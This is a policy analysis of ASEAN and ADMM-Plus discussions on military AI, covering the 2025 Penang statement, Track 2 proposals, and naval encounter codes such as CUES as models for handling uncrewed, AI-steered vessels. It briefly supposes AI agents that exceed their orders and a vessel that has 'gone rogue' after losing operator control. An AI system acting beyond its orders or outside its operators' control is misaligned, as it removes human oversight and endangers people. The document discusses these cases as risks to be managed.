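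The third commitment is to build up knowledge of AI through three bodies. Two of them, the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network and the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, belong to ASEAN's own defence ministries. American and Chinese officers also sit on the third, the ADMM-Plus working group on cyber security, but the stated purpose of using it is to build ASEAN's "collective AI knowledge and capacity".

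In the fourth commitment, the ministers encouraged all ADMM-Plus working groups to include AI in their work "where appropriate", both to use its advantages and to address its risks. This is the only commitment that formally brings the risks of military AI to bodies that include the United States and China.

The ASEAN ministers could only encourage discussion of military AI in the groups they share with eight partner countries, because they cannot give those groups orders. Before the United States and China could discuss it in one of these groups, the two countries that co-chair the group would have to put AI into its plan, and the other members would have to accept this. Washington and Beijing would then need to send people who understand the systems. At any stage, a government could decide that AI was not "appropriate" for that group.

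A group could also follow the ministers' advice without addressing the difficult part. The mine clearance group, for instance, could compare software that finds buried mines in drone photographs. That would be useful and might save lives, but it would not help an American officer understand what a Chinese drone is about to do.

The timing was also awkward, because the groups' current cycle runs from 2024 to 2027 and the co-chairs had presumably settled much of their programme before the ministers met in Penang. Officials from ASEAN and the partners discussed the co-chairs for 2027 to 2030 in a video meeting on 20 May 2026, according to The Star's *Philippines readies for high-level Asean defence meet* (2026), and returned to the question in June. A pair of co-chairs who want to work on AI would probably achieve more than further encouragement from the ministers.

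The cyber security group is the obvious one to begin work on AI, since the ministers mentioned it by name and AI agents that exceed their orders would fit its subject well. But there is little public evidence that it has begun. The ADMM and the ADMM-Plus each listed the group in a text adopted in Kuala Lumpur in autumn 2025. Neither text mentioned any work by the group on AI or named its co-chairs, so an outsider could not learn from them whom to ask whether the Penang request had reached the group.

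### The proposals made in Pattaya

The Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a Track 2 body, held the most detailed discussion of what should follow the statement. It met in Pattaya, Thailand, from 26 to 29 August 2025 to advise the ADMM on AI. The Thai armed forces' Strategic Studies Center organised the meeting.

The label "Track 2" slightly overstates how unofficial the event was, because many of the speakers were serving officers. They did not commit their governments to anything, but they worked much closer to them than university scholars do. Nine countries took part. Cambodia was the only ASEAN member at the time that did not, perhaps because it had fought a short border war with the host a month earlier.

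NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records what each speaker wanted the ADMM to do. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each sent speakers from two institutions, who sometimes wanted different things.

| Country | Speaker's institution | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | Defence ministry's research institute | A code of practice for defence AI, and a joint research consortium |
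| Indonesia | Armed forces' strategic studies centre | A permanent working group on AI in defence, and a code of responsible military AI |
| Indonesia | Defence university | A binding code of conduct with limits on operations |
| Laos | Defence ministry | Shared ethical guidelines, developed through existing bodies |
| Malaysia | Institute of Defence and Security | Common guidelines soon, and binding regional policies later |
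| Malaysia | National Defence University | AI security as a task for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, with no new body |
| Myanmar | Armed forces' training office | A shared framework for responsible use, with help from the ADMM-Plus partners |
| Philippines | National Defense College | ASEAN guidelines on responsible use |
| Philippines | Armed forces' strategy office | Extension of ASEAN's civilian guide on AI ethics to defence |
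| Singapore | S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies | Better use of existing bodies to monitor risks, and AI in non-combat activities |
| Thailand | Strategic Studies Center | Shared ethical standards and scenario-based exercises |
| Vietnam | Institute for defence strategy and history | A code of AI governance with guidelines, as a legal foundation |

Almost everyone wanted a common standard, but they disagreed about how strong it should be. The Indonesian defence university proposed a binding code. The Malaysian institute wanted to start with guidelines and move to binding rules later. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, the Singaporean speaker, did not ask for a code and focused on making better use of ASEAN's existing bodies.

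For the United States and China, which ASEAN body would do the work matters more. A permanent working group under the ADMM would consist of ASEAN members, as the Cyber Defence Network does. Either could produce a good code without any American or Chinese officer helping to write it. Adam Leong Kok Wey, of Malaysia's National Defence University, even wanted the network to become an AI security hub that coordinated offensive operations, which ASEAN would be unlikely to invite the two powers to observe.

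Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar focused more on help from outside ASEAN. He suggested that the United States, China, Japan and the European Union could help ASEAN with training and technology, and wanted the ADMM-Plus countries involved in keeping its rules in line with global standards. He also thought ASEAN's procedures preserved trust but could slow down a serious policy on AI.

Brunei's proposal came closest to something the United States and China have since discussed themselves. Its code of practice would have included common standards for managing incidents. Such standards might specify whom an officer should call when an uncrewed boat stops responding, and what to disclose about it. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents a year later, but they still had to settle much the same questions.

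The speakers repeated most of the ministers' worries. Officers from Indonesia, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam all mentioned an arms race, and several people worried about overreliance on machines or about miscalculation. The report does not record anyone mentioning that AI could lower the threshold for conflict. The Lao and Vietnamese officers listed less danger to soldiers among AI's benefits. That benefit is real, but it might also make a government more willing to fight.

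By the end, the group had agreed on a milder list of recommendations. It recommended that the ADMM develop a code of responsible military AI and a code of practice, aligned with the laws of war, but did not explain how the two would differ. It also recommended a long-term roadmap and more use of AI in the ADMM-Plus working groups and in confidence-building measures. It now said only that the ministers "could look into" a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats. It dropped the permanent working group, the word "binding" and Brunei's point about incidents.

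The chairman was to send the report to the ministers through their senior officials. At a video meeting in 2026, those officials heard about the network's recent work and considered draft declarations for the year, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Sr. Lt. Gen. Nguyen Truong Thang attends ADSOM*. The proposals probably reached those officials, but the ministers have not announced either code.

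### Kuala Lumpur and the question of the date

In late October 2025, the ministers briefly appeared set to adopt a second statement on AI. Before the meetings in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, told reporters that they would adopt a joint statement on AI in defence. The Star reported this under the headline *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* and quoted Khaled as saying that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks".

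In fact, Khaled was describing the Penang statement, which was eight months old. In the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration, adopted on 31 October, the ministers "welcome" the AI statement and date its adoption to 26 February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Khaled also said that 25 initiatives would be a record for a single year, so he may have been counting texts from earlier in 2025 along with the new ones.

In the declaration, the ministers also emphasised the Penang statement's role in promoting collaboration to improve their "collective defence capabilities in AI", and presented it as evidence of their active role on "non-traditional security challenges". ASEAN usually uses that phrase for disasters, disease, piracy and terrorism, whereas an arms race between states is a traditional security problem. The ministers' summary did not mention human control or any of the four risks.

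The ministers also adopted guidelines and a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, one of the bodies through which they had promised to build their knowledge of AI. Unlike the Penang statement, the roadmap has milestones, but the declaration presents them as steps towards better cyber defence and does not connect them with AI.

The next day the ministers met their eight partners, and the ADMM-Plus adopted its anniversary statement, which did not mention AI. The nineteen governments named all seven working groups and promised to deal with "current and emerging security challenges", and they could easily have added a brief reference to the Penang request there.

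Nobody has explained the omission. Anniversary texts are mostly congratulatory, so the drafters may not have considered AI. Or Malaysia may have expected an objection from the Trump administration, which was already wary of international rules on AI.

The ADMM-Plus can adopt a statement on a single subject, as it did on women, peace and security in 2023 and on natural disasters in 2024. None of the titles ASEAN lists from 2021 to 2025 mentions AI. Malaysia probably had the best opportunity so far to secure a statement on AI, because it chaired both meetings in 2025 and ASEAN's members had already accepted a text.

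### From Manila's priorities to Cebu

The Philippines began its year as chair by naming AI as a priority. At an event in Makati on 4 December 2025, a senior official read out a message from Teodoro promising to build on progress in several areas. Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN* (2025) reported that these included AI, maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping. Teodoro did not promise a new agreement on AI, but it was reasonable to expect further discussion of it.

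Later public accounts of the preparations do not mention AI. Daily Tribune's *Philippines convenes ASEAN defense officials meeting in Manila* (2026) reports that senior officials' deputies met in Manila on 30 and 31 March 2026 and discussed existing projects in maritime security, cyber security, disaster relief, military medicine and peacekeeping. AI may have come up under cyber security. The May meeting with the partners dealt mainly with young people's contribution to peace.

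ASEAN's leaders took a similar line at their summit in Cebu on 8 May. In the defence paragraph of the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026), they noted the Philippines' initiatives on youth, peace and security and looked forward to the working groups' main activities, but did not mention AI. Elsewhere, they discussed AI as a tool for small businesses and health services, and planned a declaration on its use by small businesses. ASEAN is therefore willing to make promises about AI, but seems to find this much easier for civilian uses than for military ones.

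By late June officials were reviewing the texts for the ministers to adopt. Bernama's *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives* (2026) described them as a joint declaration and a statement. The ministers adopted two such documents in Cebu on 28 October. One marked fifty years of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, ASEAN's basic agreement on peaceful relations, and the other twenty years of the ADMM.

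Neither document has AI in its title. Angeles described them as reaffirming shared principles, regional cooperation and ASEAN centrality. Either could still contain a clause on AI, just as the long Kuala Lumpur declaration contained a line about the Penang statement, but that description gives no reason to expect a new commitment.

Teodoro set out unity, practical cooperation and candid discussion of threats as priorities for the ASEAN-only meeting, according to *Stronger regional unity essential — Gibo* (Angeles, 2026). The same newspaper reported five new cooperation initiatives at that meeting, one of which may involve AI. Singapore's defence ministry did not mention AI in its account of the following day's ADMM-Plus, at least as AsiaOne reported it.

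As chair, the Philippines had many demands on its attention, including two anniversaries and a serious dispute with China. Still, the Penang statement gave it no reason to do more on military AI. If the ministers had asked for a progress report within two years, for example, Philippine officials would have had to write one before the Cebu meeting.

### Training first, or hard questions first

The ministers' decision to start with training and technology is defensible, because governments cannot sensibly agree on limits to systems that some of them barely know. At Pattaya, Lieutenant Colonel Souksan Khaiphom of Laos described the gap between ASEAN's members as a key challenge, and Win Bo said some members were short of money and infrastructure. If the United States proposed that every AI targeting system should pass a certain test before use, a ministry without its own specialists would have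 to ask a larger partner whether the test was any good, and the answer it got might depend on whether it asked Washington or Beijing.

Training is also uncontroversial, which helps in a forum that works by consensus. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh of Vietnam recommended starting research and use in less sensitive fields. Faizal went further and suggested that exercises involving some AI could help ASEAN work out confidence-building measures. Officers who have watched a disaster-relief drone lose its signal during an exercise will have better ideas about what a navy should do when an armed drone loses its signal.

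The argument against focusing on training is that it can indefinitely delay discussion of the difficult subjects. In Penang, the ministers warned of an arms race but also promised to improve one another's military AI. Training may well lead forces to use AI more safely, but it is also likely to increase how much they use it. The ministers said they would close the gaps "progressively" but did not say how much progress they would need before discussing limits.

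Outside help carries risks. The participants in Pattaya worried about dependence on foreign technology companies, partly because of what they had seen in Ukraine. If the United States and China both offer courses and equipment, the working groups could become another place where they compete for customers.

The case for putting training first is weak for the United States and China. Both have specialists and money, but each lacks knowledge of how the other's systems behave and what the other's officers would do after a failure, and each has reasons to keep such information about itself secret. A course that teaches Lao or Cambodian officers about machine learning is worth running for their sake, but it does not give either power this knowledge.

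The working groups could run a cyber exercise about a runaway AI agent from a fictional country. Officers from the smaller forces would learn to trace the agent, while the American and Chinese teams would have to decide whom to warn and how much to admit. Neither team would need to reveal anything about a real system. The Penang statement already encourages this kind of work, and the cyber group's co-chairs for 2027 to 2030 could include the exercise in their first plan.

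## Codes for encounters at sea and in the air as a model for military AI

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is a voluntary set of signals and manoeuvres for rival navies that meet unexpectedly. Navy chiefs adopted it in Qingdao, China, in April 2014, and the United States and China drew on it in bilateral rules that November. The ADMM-Plus helped to spread it in 2018, when its ministers committed their governments to it in writing. A similar code could work for uncrewed ships and aircraft, because other armed forces can see how these behave. It would do much less about AI that advises a commander or breaks into a network.

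### From Qingdao to the defence ministers

CUES came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, where navy chiefs meet every two years, not from an ASEAN forum. *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) traced the idea to a 1994 New Zealand proposal. China alone rejected a draft in 2012 (Le Mière, *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*, 2014).

In December 2013 the American cruiser *Cowpens* had to manoeuvre sharply to avoid a Chinese navy ship in the South China Sea. *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines* (Marshall, 2014) reports that the Pentagon linked the new Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) to that near-collision. In April 2014 China hosted the Western Pacific Naval Symposium and voted for the code. The drafters had written three times that CUES was not binding, which probably made it easier to accept.

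That November the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the memorandum cites CUES as a source of guidance.

It is not entirely clear when the ADMM-Plus took up the code. The Nation's *Asean defence chiefs ink world's first multilateral air code* reported that the eight partners had signed on at the 2017 meeting. But two days after that meeting, RSIS (2017), a Singapore research school, still wrote of adoption as a hope. The commitment was clear by 2018, when all eighteen governments reaffirmed in a joint statement that they were committed to "subscribing to" CUES (ADMM-Plus 2018). Ships from the ADMM-Plus countries, including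 the United States and China, practised it in the maritime security group's 2019 exercise. The ministers again endorsed exercising the code in December 2020 (ADMM-Plus 2020).

Singapore, which chaired the 2018 meeting, also wanted a code for the air. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their Guidelines for Air Military Encounters on 19 October, and the next day the eight partners gave the guidelines "in-principle" support. The partners agreed to explore applying them across all eighteen countries, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *ASEAN and Eight Partners to Strengthen Counter-Terrorism Cooperation* (2018). The South China Morning Post thought formal adoption might follow in 2019. In *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*, Koh (2023) still described the partners' support as in principle.

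Naval officers wrote CUES, and the United States and China had adapted it for their own use before the ADMM-Plus endorsed it. ASEAN wrote the air guidelines and then invited the partners to join. The partners had less reason to hurry, because the United States and China already had more detailed air rules of their own. Still, the comparison suggests that the ADMM-Plus is better at spreading a military rule that the two powers have accepted than at persuading them to accept a new one.

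### What the code prescribes

The English text of CUES, reprinted with a translation on a Japanese blog in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), mostly covers ordinary seamanship. Captains should keep a safe speed and distance and stay out of another navy's formation. They should avoid anything that looks like the start of an attack, such as pointing guns or fire-control radar, which guides weapons onto a target. They should not shine lights on another ship's bridge or use lasers in a way that injures people or damages equipment.

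The code also sets out how ships that don't know each other communicate. The calling crew uses English on a standard radio channel and identifies its ship and nationality. If the crew can't identify the other vessel, it addresses an "unknown station" and adds details such as that vessel's position, course and speed. Both crews then use a list of standard signals, so a Vietnamese officer and a Korean officer understand "turn port 270" the same way.

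CUES sets no minimum distance between ships. Captains decide what distance is safe based on the weather, the traffic, how well both ships handle and what they understand of the other captain's intentions. Nobody inspects compliance, and the symposium declines to settle disputes.

ASEAN's 2018 *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* are similar in spirit. They are voluntary, apply over the high seas and are open to air forces from outside ASEAN. Under the guidelines, pilots should communicate actively, avoid reckless manoeuvres and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The guidelines also cover uncrewed aircraft.

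### What the code leaves out

CUES covers navies but not coast guards, and *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* argues that this is a serious gap because civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft are involved in most incidents in the East and South China Seas. CUES also does not cover China's maritime militia, the fishing boats that Chinese authorities organise to assert the country's claims. The Philippines proposed adding coast guards in May 2016, according to Inquirer's *PH proposes to expand agreement on air, naval encounters* (2016), and Singapore's defence minister made a similar proposal. The ADMM-Plus ministers did not include coast guards in their 2018 statement.

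The code's geographic scope is also vague. A Pentagon spokesman told MarineLink that the code applies regardless of territorial claims, but China has been ambiguous about which waters around the reefs it claims as territorial. A Chinese captain who considers a foreign destroyer an intruder may see little reason to treat the encounter as routine.

Another difficulty is that the code defines an unplanned encounter as one in which ships meet "casually or unexpectedly". Many of the tense encounters between American and Chinese forces do not fit this definition, because one side has followed the other for hours to make it leave.

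### Compliance since 2014

Sailors appear to use the code. In 2015 Admiral Michelle Howard, then the US Navy's second most senior officer, said that the American warship *Fort Worth* and a Chinese ship had used it when they met in the South China Sea. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command published her assessment that CUES had been a success.

Captains have also chosen to ignore CUES. On 30 September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 41 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a reef in the Spratly Islands. Less than three weeks later, China joined the other ADMM-Plus governments in reaffirming the code. Both CUES and the bilateral memorandum were in place when a Chinese ship crossed the *Chung-Hoon*'s bow in 2023.

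The record in the air is no better. In May 2016, eight months after the two governments agreed on their air rules, two Chinese fighters flew within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Koh found no major reported incidents from late 2018 to at least 2020 and suggested that ASEAN's guidelines might have made both powers more aware of the need for care. That is possible, but a quiet period is weak evidence, and in December 2022 a Chinese fighter came within about six metres of another American aircraft. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky intercepts in two years.

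These cases do not show that the codes are useless, because nobody publishes a count of the encounters that went well. CNAS gives an example of how a rule can help even as relations break down. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their soldiers fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs. The agreements did not prevent the fighting but may have reduced the number of deaths.

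A code like CUES can prevent accidents between crews who both want to avoid them, but it cannot stop a government from deliberately creating danger. The model is relevant to military AI because many of the feared accidents, such as those caused by a misread sensor or a lost radio link, are ones that neither side would want.

### The glider that China took

In December 2016, the *Bowditch*, an American navy survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay when a Chinese navy ship that had been following it lowered a boat and took one. The gliders measured temperature, salinity and similar conditions. When the Americans asked for the glider back, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call and left with it.

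China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and examined it in case it endangered shipping. An American official said the glider carried a notice in English marking it as US property, not to be removed from the water. The two governments then negotiated its return.

Nearly everything a code could provide was already in place. The two ships were within sight of each other, the radio worked, and the glider was marked. Both navies had adopted CUES. The bilateral memorandum rules out boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, though China could argue that a glider is not a vessel.

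This incident suggests that governments need to agree on the legal status of uncrewed craft before they agree on how to treat them. Taking a craft that has the same legal protection as a warship is a serious act against another state, but a passing crew may feel entitled to pick up one that is legally just an object in the water.

The United States and Russia had a similar problem in the air in March 2023, when a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS study, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the pilot's conduct would have violated the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

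### An AI-steered vessel meets a destroyer

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel, forty metres long and steered by AI, is patrolling west of the Philippines when a Chinese destroyer approaches. The vessel's human operators are in Hawaii, supervising several like it by satellite.

The destroyer's captain would first have to decide, with no time to consult a lawyer, whether CUES applies. Shugart thinks it does not, because the code's definition of warships excludes uncrewed vessels. But they could reasonably count as "naval auxiliaries", which CUES also covers and defines as vessels other than warships that a country's armed forces own or exclusively control. That definition does not mention a crew, and the code expressly includes uncrewed aircraft, so its drafters were not opposed to covering uncrewed craft.

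Suppose a Chinese destroyer radios an uncrewed US surface vessel, addressing it as "unknown station". If the satellite link is working, an operator in Hawaii can answer through the vessel's own transmitter, and the Chinese officer may not realise that nobody is aboard. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, all of today's uncrewed surface vessels depend on a continuous link of this kind. The link may well fail near a warship that is jamming signals to protect itself. CUES recommends that a crew suffering interference identify the source and report it, but here the interference has cut the vessel off from the operators who would make the report.

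If the link is down, only the software can answer. AI models can hold a conversation in English, and the code's standard signals leave less room for misunderstanding. But the Chinese officer also needs an assurance that the vessel will hold its course until the destroyer has passed, which is harder to provide. The officer cannot tell whether an American commander backs that assurance, or whether the program that is talking has any control over the program that is steering.

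Some of the other signals would still work. The vessel can show navigation lights and sound a horn automatically. It might be able to read signal flags with its cameras, but it would need machinery to raise its own. A ship that has broken down should give at least six short blasts and show two black balls by day or two red lights at night. An uncrewed vessel could do this too, but the signal might mislead, because other captains would think the ship was disabled and could not get out of the way. CUES has no signal for a vessel that has lost contact with its operators but may still be steaming at twenty knots under autonomous control.

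The vessel suddenly turns towards the destroyer from two kilometres away. Its cameras have detected a line of fishing buoys, and the software has chosen the shortest way round them. The Chinese captain knows that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives. If the two vessels are closing at forty knots, the captain has about a minute and a half to decide whether this boat is carrying explosives too.

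When the link returns, the operators in Hawaii see that the destroyer has switched on its fire-control radar and is turning. They may think it is preparing to fire, or that China wants to seize the vessel as it seized the glider. They might also suspect a test, since CNAS notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system to see how it reacts.

CUES would still help the captain somewhat. A captain trained in it would keep a safe distance early on, call before doing anything else and avoid using fire-control radar as a warning. It would help less with understanding the turn, because a captain can assume that the people aboard a crewed ship do not want to die, but this vessel has no crew.

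The same problem would arise if the vessel were Chinese and the destroyer American. Neither navy can solve it by training only its own crews.

### Proposals for military AI

Most current proposals go back to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), in which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which reduced the number and severity of collisions without ending them. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near other countries' forces. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the two militaries, and a hotline.

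Few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours that day on such measures for uncrewed systems than everyone else had ever spent before.

The table matches the main proposals with the ADMM-Plus bodies that seem best placed to take them up. None of these bodies has adopted any of the proposals.

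| Proposed measure | ADMM-Plus body that could carry it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Extend CUES to uncrewed vessels | Maritime security group | Navy chiefs would have to amend the code |
| Mark uncrewed or autonomous craft | Maritime security group | Others cannot check how autonomous a craft is |
| Give notice of deployments | Maritime security group | Notice may seem to concede a territorial claim |
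| Signal a loss of control | Maritime security group, with the cyber group | A navy would be admitting failure and might lose the craft |
| Set up an incident line | Cyber security group | China may not answer during a crisis |
| Close some areas to autonomous systems | Ministers | The riskiest areas are the disputed ones |
| Share methods for testing military AI | Cyber security group | Better testing could give a rival better weapons |
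| Adopt an autonomous incidents agreement | Ministers | The United States and China would have to agree on it first |

No working group covers aviation, so rules for uncrewed aircraft would have to come from elsewhere. ASEAN's defence officials prepared the air guidelines and could add an annex on autonomous aircraft without waiting for the partners. But the annex would do little about the most dangerous encounters unless the United States and China applied it.

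Extending CUES is the most practical first step. Shugart suggests that Washington, preferably with allies and partners, could declare that it will apply the code and the bilateral rules to uncrewed craft. It could then negotiate small amendments with China and attempt a fuller agreement later. The declaration would be quick, but Shugart concedes that it might make China more suspicious. Shugart lists Indonesia and Singapore among the possible partners, and Beijing might accept the idea more readily if one of them proposed it.

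Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous a system is. But the same vessel may switch between remote control and steering itself within a day, and its owner might have reasons to lie about which is in use. CNAS lists this among the things that other countries cannot readily verify. Marking a vessel simply as uncrewed would be better, because that is easier to check and a captain who meets it would know that there may be nobody to answer the radio.

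Advance notice would help a captain recognise an unfamiliar vessel. The United States and China already have a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. But a notice about disputed waters can look like a request for permission. For that reason, China might welcome an American notice, and the US Navy would refuse to send one. Both navies also want to keep some of their uncrewed craft hidden.

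Shugart proposes a signal to announce that an uncrewed platform has "gone rogue", which would fill the gap in the breakdown signals. The vessel could broadcast automatically that its operators had lost control but that its engines were still running. Because this would alert others to a chance to seize the vessel, states would also need to promise not to board or salvage it, perhaps by extending the promise in the 2014 memorandum. A navy might still keep quiet and hope to regain control before anyone noticed.

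An incident line would be too slow to help a captain with ninety seconds to act, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when each government is deciding whether the other acted intentionally. The cyber group's contact directory or ASEAN's communications system could back up the planned US–China channel for AI incidents, but neither would help if China refused to answer, as it did after the balloon incident.

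Shared testing methods aim to prevent faults instead of managing their consequences. Horowitz and Scharre think governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what a system can do. They acknowledge that this might help an adversary field more effective weapons, and that a government would have to decide whether it fears a rival's reliable AI more than its unreliable AI. Both navies have good reason to prefer reliable AI in a vessel that might otherwise mistake a destroyer's turn for an attack.

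They also discuss a rule that a country could announce by itself, under which its autonomous vessels would fire only if fired on first. If every navy did the same, no vessel would start a fight as long as the software could reliably recognise a shot. But if one vessel mistook a signal flare for gunfire, it would open fire, and the other vessel would then return fire in compliance with the rule.

Both CNAS studies also discuss keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles, which would go further than the Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would have to settle this outside the working groups.

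The idea has attracted some interest in China. Horowitz and Scharre cite a 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that included military AI. Zhou used the 1972 agreement as an example and had written approvingly of CUES in 2014. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* again suggested an autonomous incidents agreement, citing the Lima statement as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

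### Ships can be seen and software cannot

Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can watch what an autonomous vessel does and judge whether it follows the rules, even if they cannot read its software. This is a good answer to the usual objection to using naval codes as a model for military AI, which is that these codes work because everyone can see a ship, while nobody outside a navy can inspect its software.

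CUES covers distance, speed, lights and radio calls, which both sides can observe and record. An American captain can follow it without knowing a Chinese captain's orders or intentions. CNAS therefore recommends rules about position, movement, markings and broadcasts. It advises against relying on rules about how a vessel will respond to an attack, because nobody can check those in advance.

Watching an AI system is nevertheless less informative than watching a crew. A navy can replace the software on fifty vessels overnight, and a year of good behaviour under the old version may then be little guide to how the new one will behave. A tired officer's mistake affects the course of one vessel, but a software fault can send every vessel that uses the program the wrong way in the same situation.

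CUES also relies heavily on judgement. It refers to good seamanship and what a "prudent commander" would avoid, and leaves the safe distance to the captain. Current AI models can interpret broad instructions, such as defending a claim without starting a war, and explain the trade-offs, so Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 argument that even the most advanced AI could not understand such instructions is out of date. But a model that understands an instruction in a test may not apply it reliably during an unfamiliar encounter, with a damaged camera and a warship nearby. A navy might prefer fixed limits, but would then have to choose the numbers that the code's drafters avoided.

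More fundamentally, uncrewed vessels weaken the main reason for obeying the rules. Horowitz and Scharre say that the best rules are those a country would harm its own interests by breaking. Collision rules between crewed ships come close to this because a collision could kill people on both ships. A destroyer that bumps a small uncrewed vessel risks little damage to itself. The Russian pilot who flew into a drone's path over the Black Sea took a real risk, but the drone's crew were safe on the ground, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

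Some strategists see an advantage in this, because a government can accept the loss of a drone without retaliating, as Trump did in 2019. Shugart notes that both sides might therefore use uncrewed craft to show resolve in a crisis. In exercises, players sometimes had reason to set aside the proposed rules to do this. A code that treated every uncrewed vessel like a warship might remove a way out of a crisis. That is a reasonable argument against severe penalties for damaging uncrewed vessels, but it does not weaken the case for better signals, because a government that sends a limited message needs the other side to understand it.

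The comparison with ships mostly fails for AI used only inside a headquarters or a computer network. If a targeting system recommends the wrong building or a warning system reports a false attack, other countries see only the decision that follows and cannot tell what part AI played in it. An AI agent in a computer network leaves traces, but investigators may need weeks to work out whose it was. Under CUES, ships start by identifying themselves to each other, whereas a state using an AI agent to spy wants to hide its identity.

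The maritime security group could test the idea by adding uncrewed vessels to an exercise that already includes CUES. Each navy would send one vessel, cut its control link at an agreed time, and let the other navies approach it, call it by radio and record how it responded. The American and Chinese crews would see how each other's vessels behave without a link, which they could not learn from exchanging documents. But each navy would also be showing its rival how to provoke or confuse its vessels, and might load less aggressive software for the exercise than it uses on patrol.

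## The East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum

Leaders and foreign ministers run the East Asia Summit (EAS) and the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), and they have said much less about military AI than ASEAN's defence ministers. In statements issued between October 2025 and July 2026, they mentioned AI six times, never in connection with armed forces. Neither Trump nor Xi took part in the EAS in Manila in November 2026. The ARF's work on cyber incidents could serve as a model for AI incidents, but there is little public evidence of how it performs in practice.

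### Six mentions of AI

The chairman's statement of the East Asia Summit (2025) followed the leaders' meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 27 October 2025. Foreign ministers from the same nineteen countries met in Manila on 23 July 2026 to prepare the next summit, and the Philippines recorded their views in ASEAN's *Chair's Statement of the 16th East Asia Summit (EAS) Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). The ARF's ministers also met in Manila that day. The table lists every mention of AI in the statements from the three meetings.

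| Statement | Subject | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| EAS leaders, October 2025 | Energy | AI is among the new energy technologies worth advancing |
| EAS leaders, October 2025 | Digital economy | Support for AI development, and for AI safety and governance |
| EAS foreign ministers, July 2026 | Crime | Online scam networks increasingly use AI |
| EAS foreign ministers, July 2026 | Digital economy | Support for AI development, with a note that safety and governance are important |
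| EAS foreign ministers, July 2026 | Emerging technologies | Countries should work together more closely |
| ARF foreign ministers, July 2026 | Security of information technology | AI is one of the challenges in a fast-changing field |

The ARF's mention comes closest to a military subject, because an AI agent that breaks into a defence network is an information security problem. But the ministers did not say they had anything like this in mind.

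The wording on safety also weakened slightly. In 2025 the leaders supported "AI safety and governance", while the ministers in 2026 only noted its importance. This may be an accident of drafting or a concession to the Trump administration.

Military AI could easily have been included in several other paragraphs. The ARF's ministers discussed nuclear weapons at some length and expressed serious concern about renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, a war in which American forces had used AI to help choose targets. The EAS ministers welcomed practical steps in the South China Sea to reduce "the risk of accidents, misunderstandings and miscalculation", and a code for uncrewed vessels would be such a step.

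The EAS ministers' meeting lasted about two hours, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026), and the statement has 63 paragraphs, so officials must have prepared most of it in advance. A government that wants the statement to include a sentence on military AI therefore needs to propose it months before the meeting.

### Who was in the room in Manila

The 21st East Asia Summit began at 3.30 pm on 17 November 2026 and lasted about two hours, according to *東アジア首脳会議、首相がホルムズ海峡の自由な航行を要求 詐欺拠点対策で首脳声明* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese report based on a summary from the prime minister's office. Trump did not attend. 이, 박 and 손 (2026) reported for South Korea's Yonhap news agency, in *아세안 정상회의 폐막…트럼프, 쿼드·아세안 정상들과 회동(종합2보)*, that he landed at about six, roughly half an hour after the summit should have ended. He then met the leaders of Japan, Australia and India, who form the Quad with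 the United States, and joined ASEAN's leaders at a gala dinner.

Something similar happened in Manila in 2017, when the summit ran late and Trump flew home before the main session. Rex Tillerson, then secretary of state, attended in his place.

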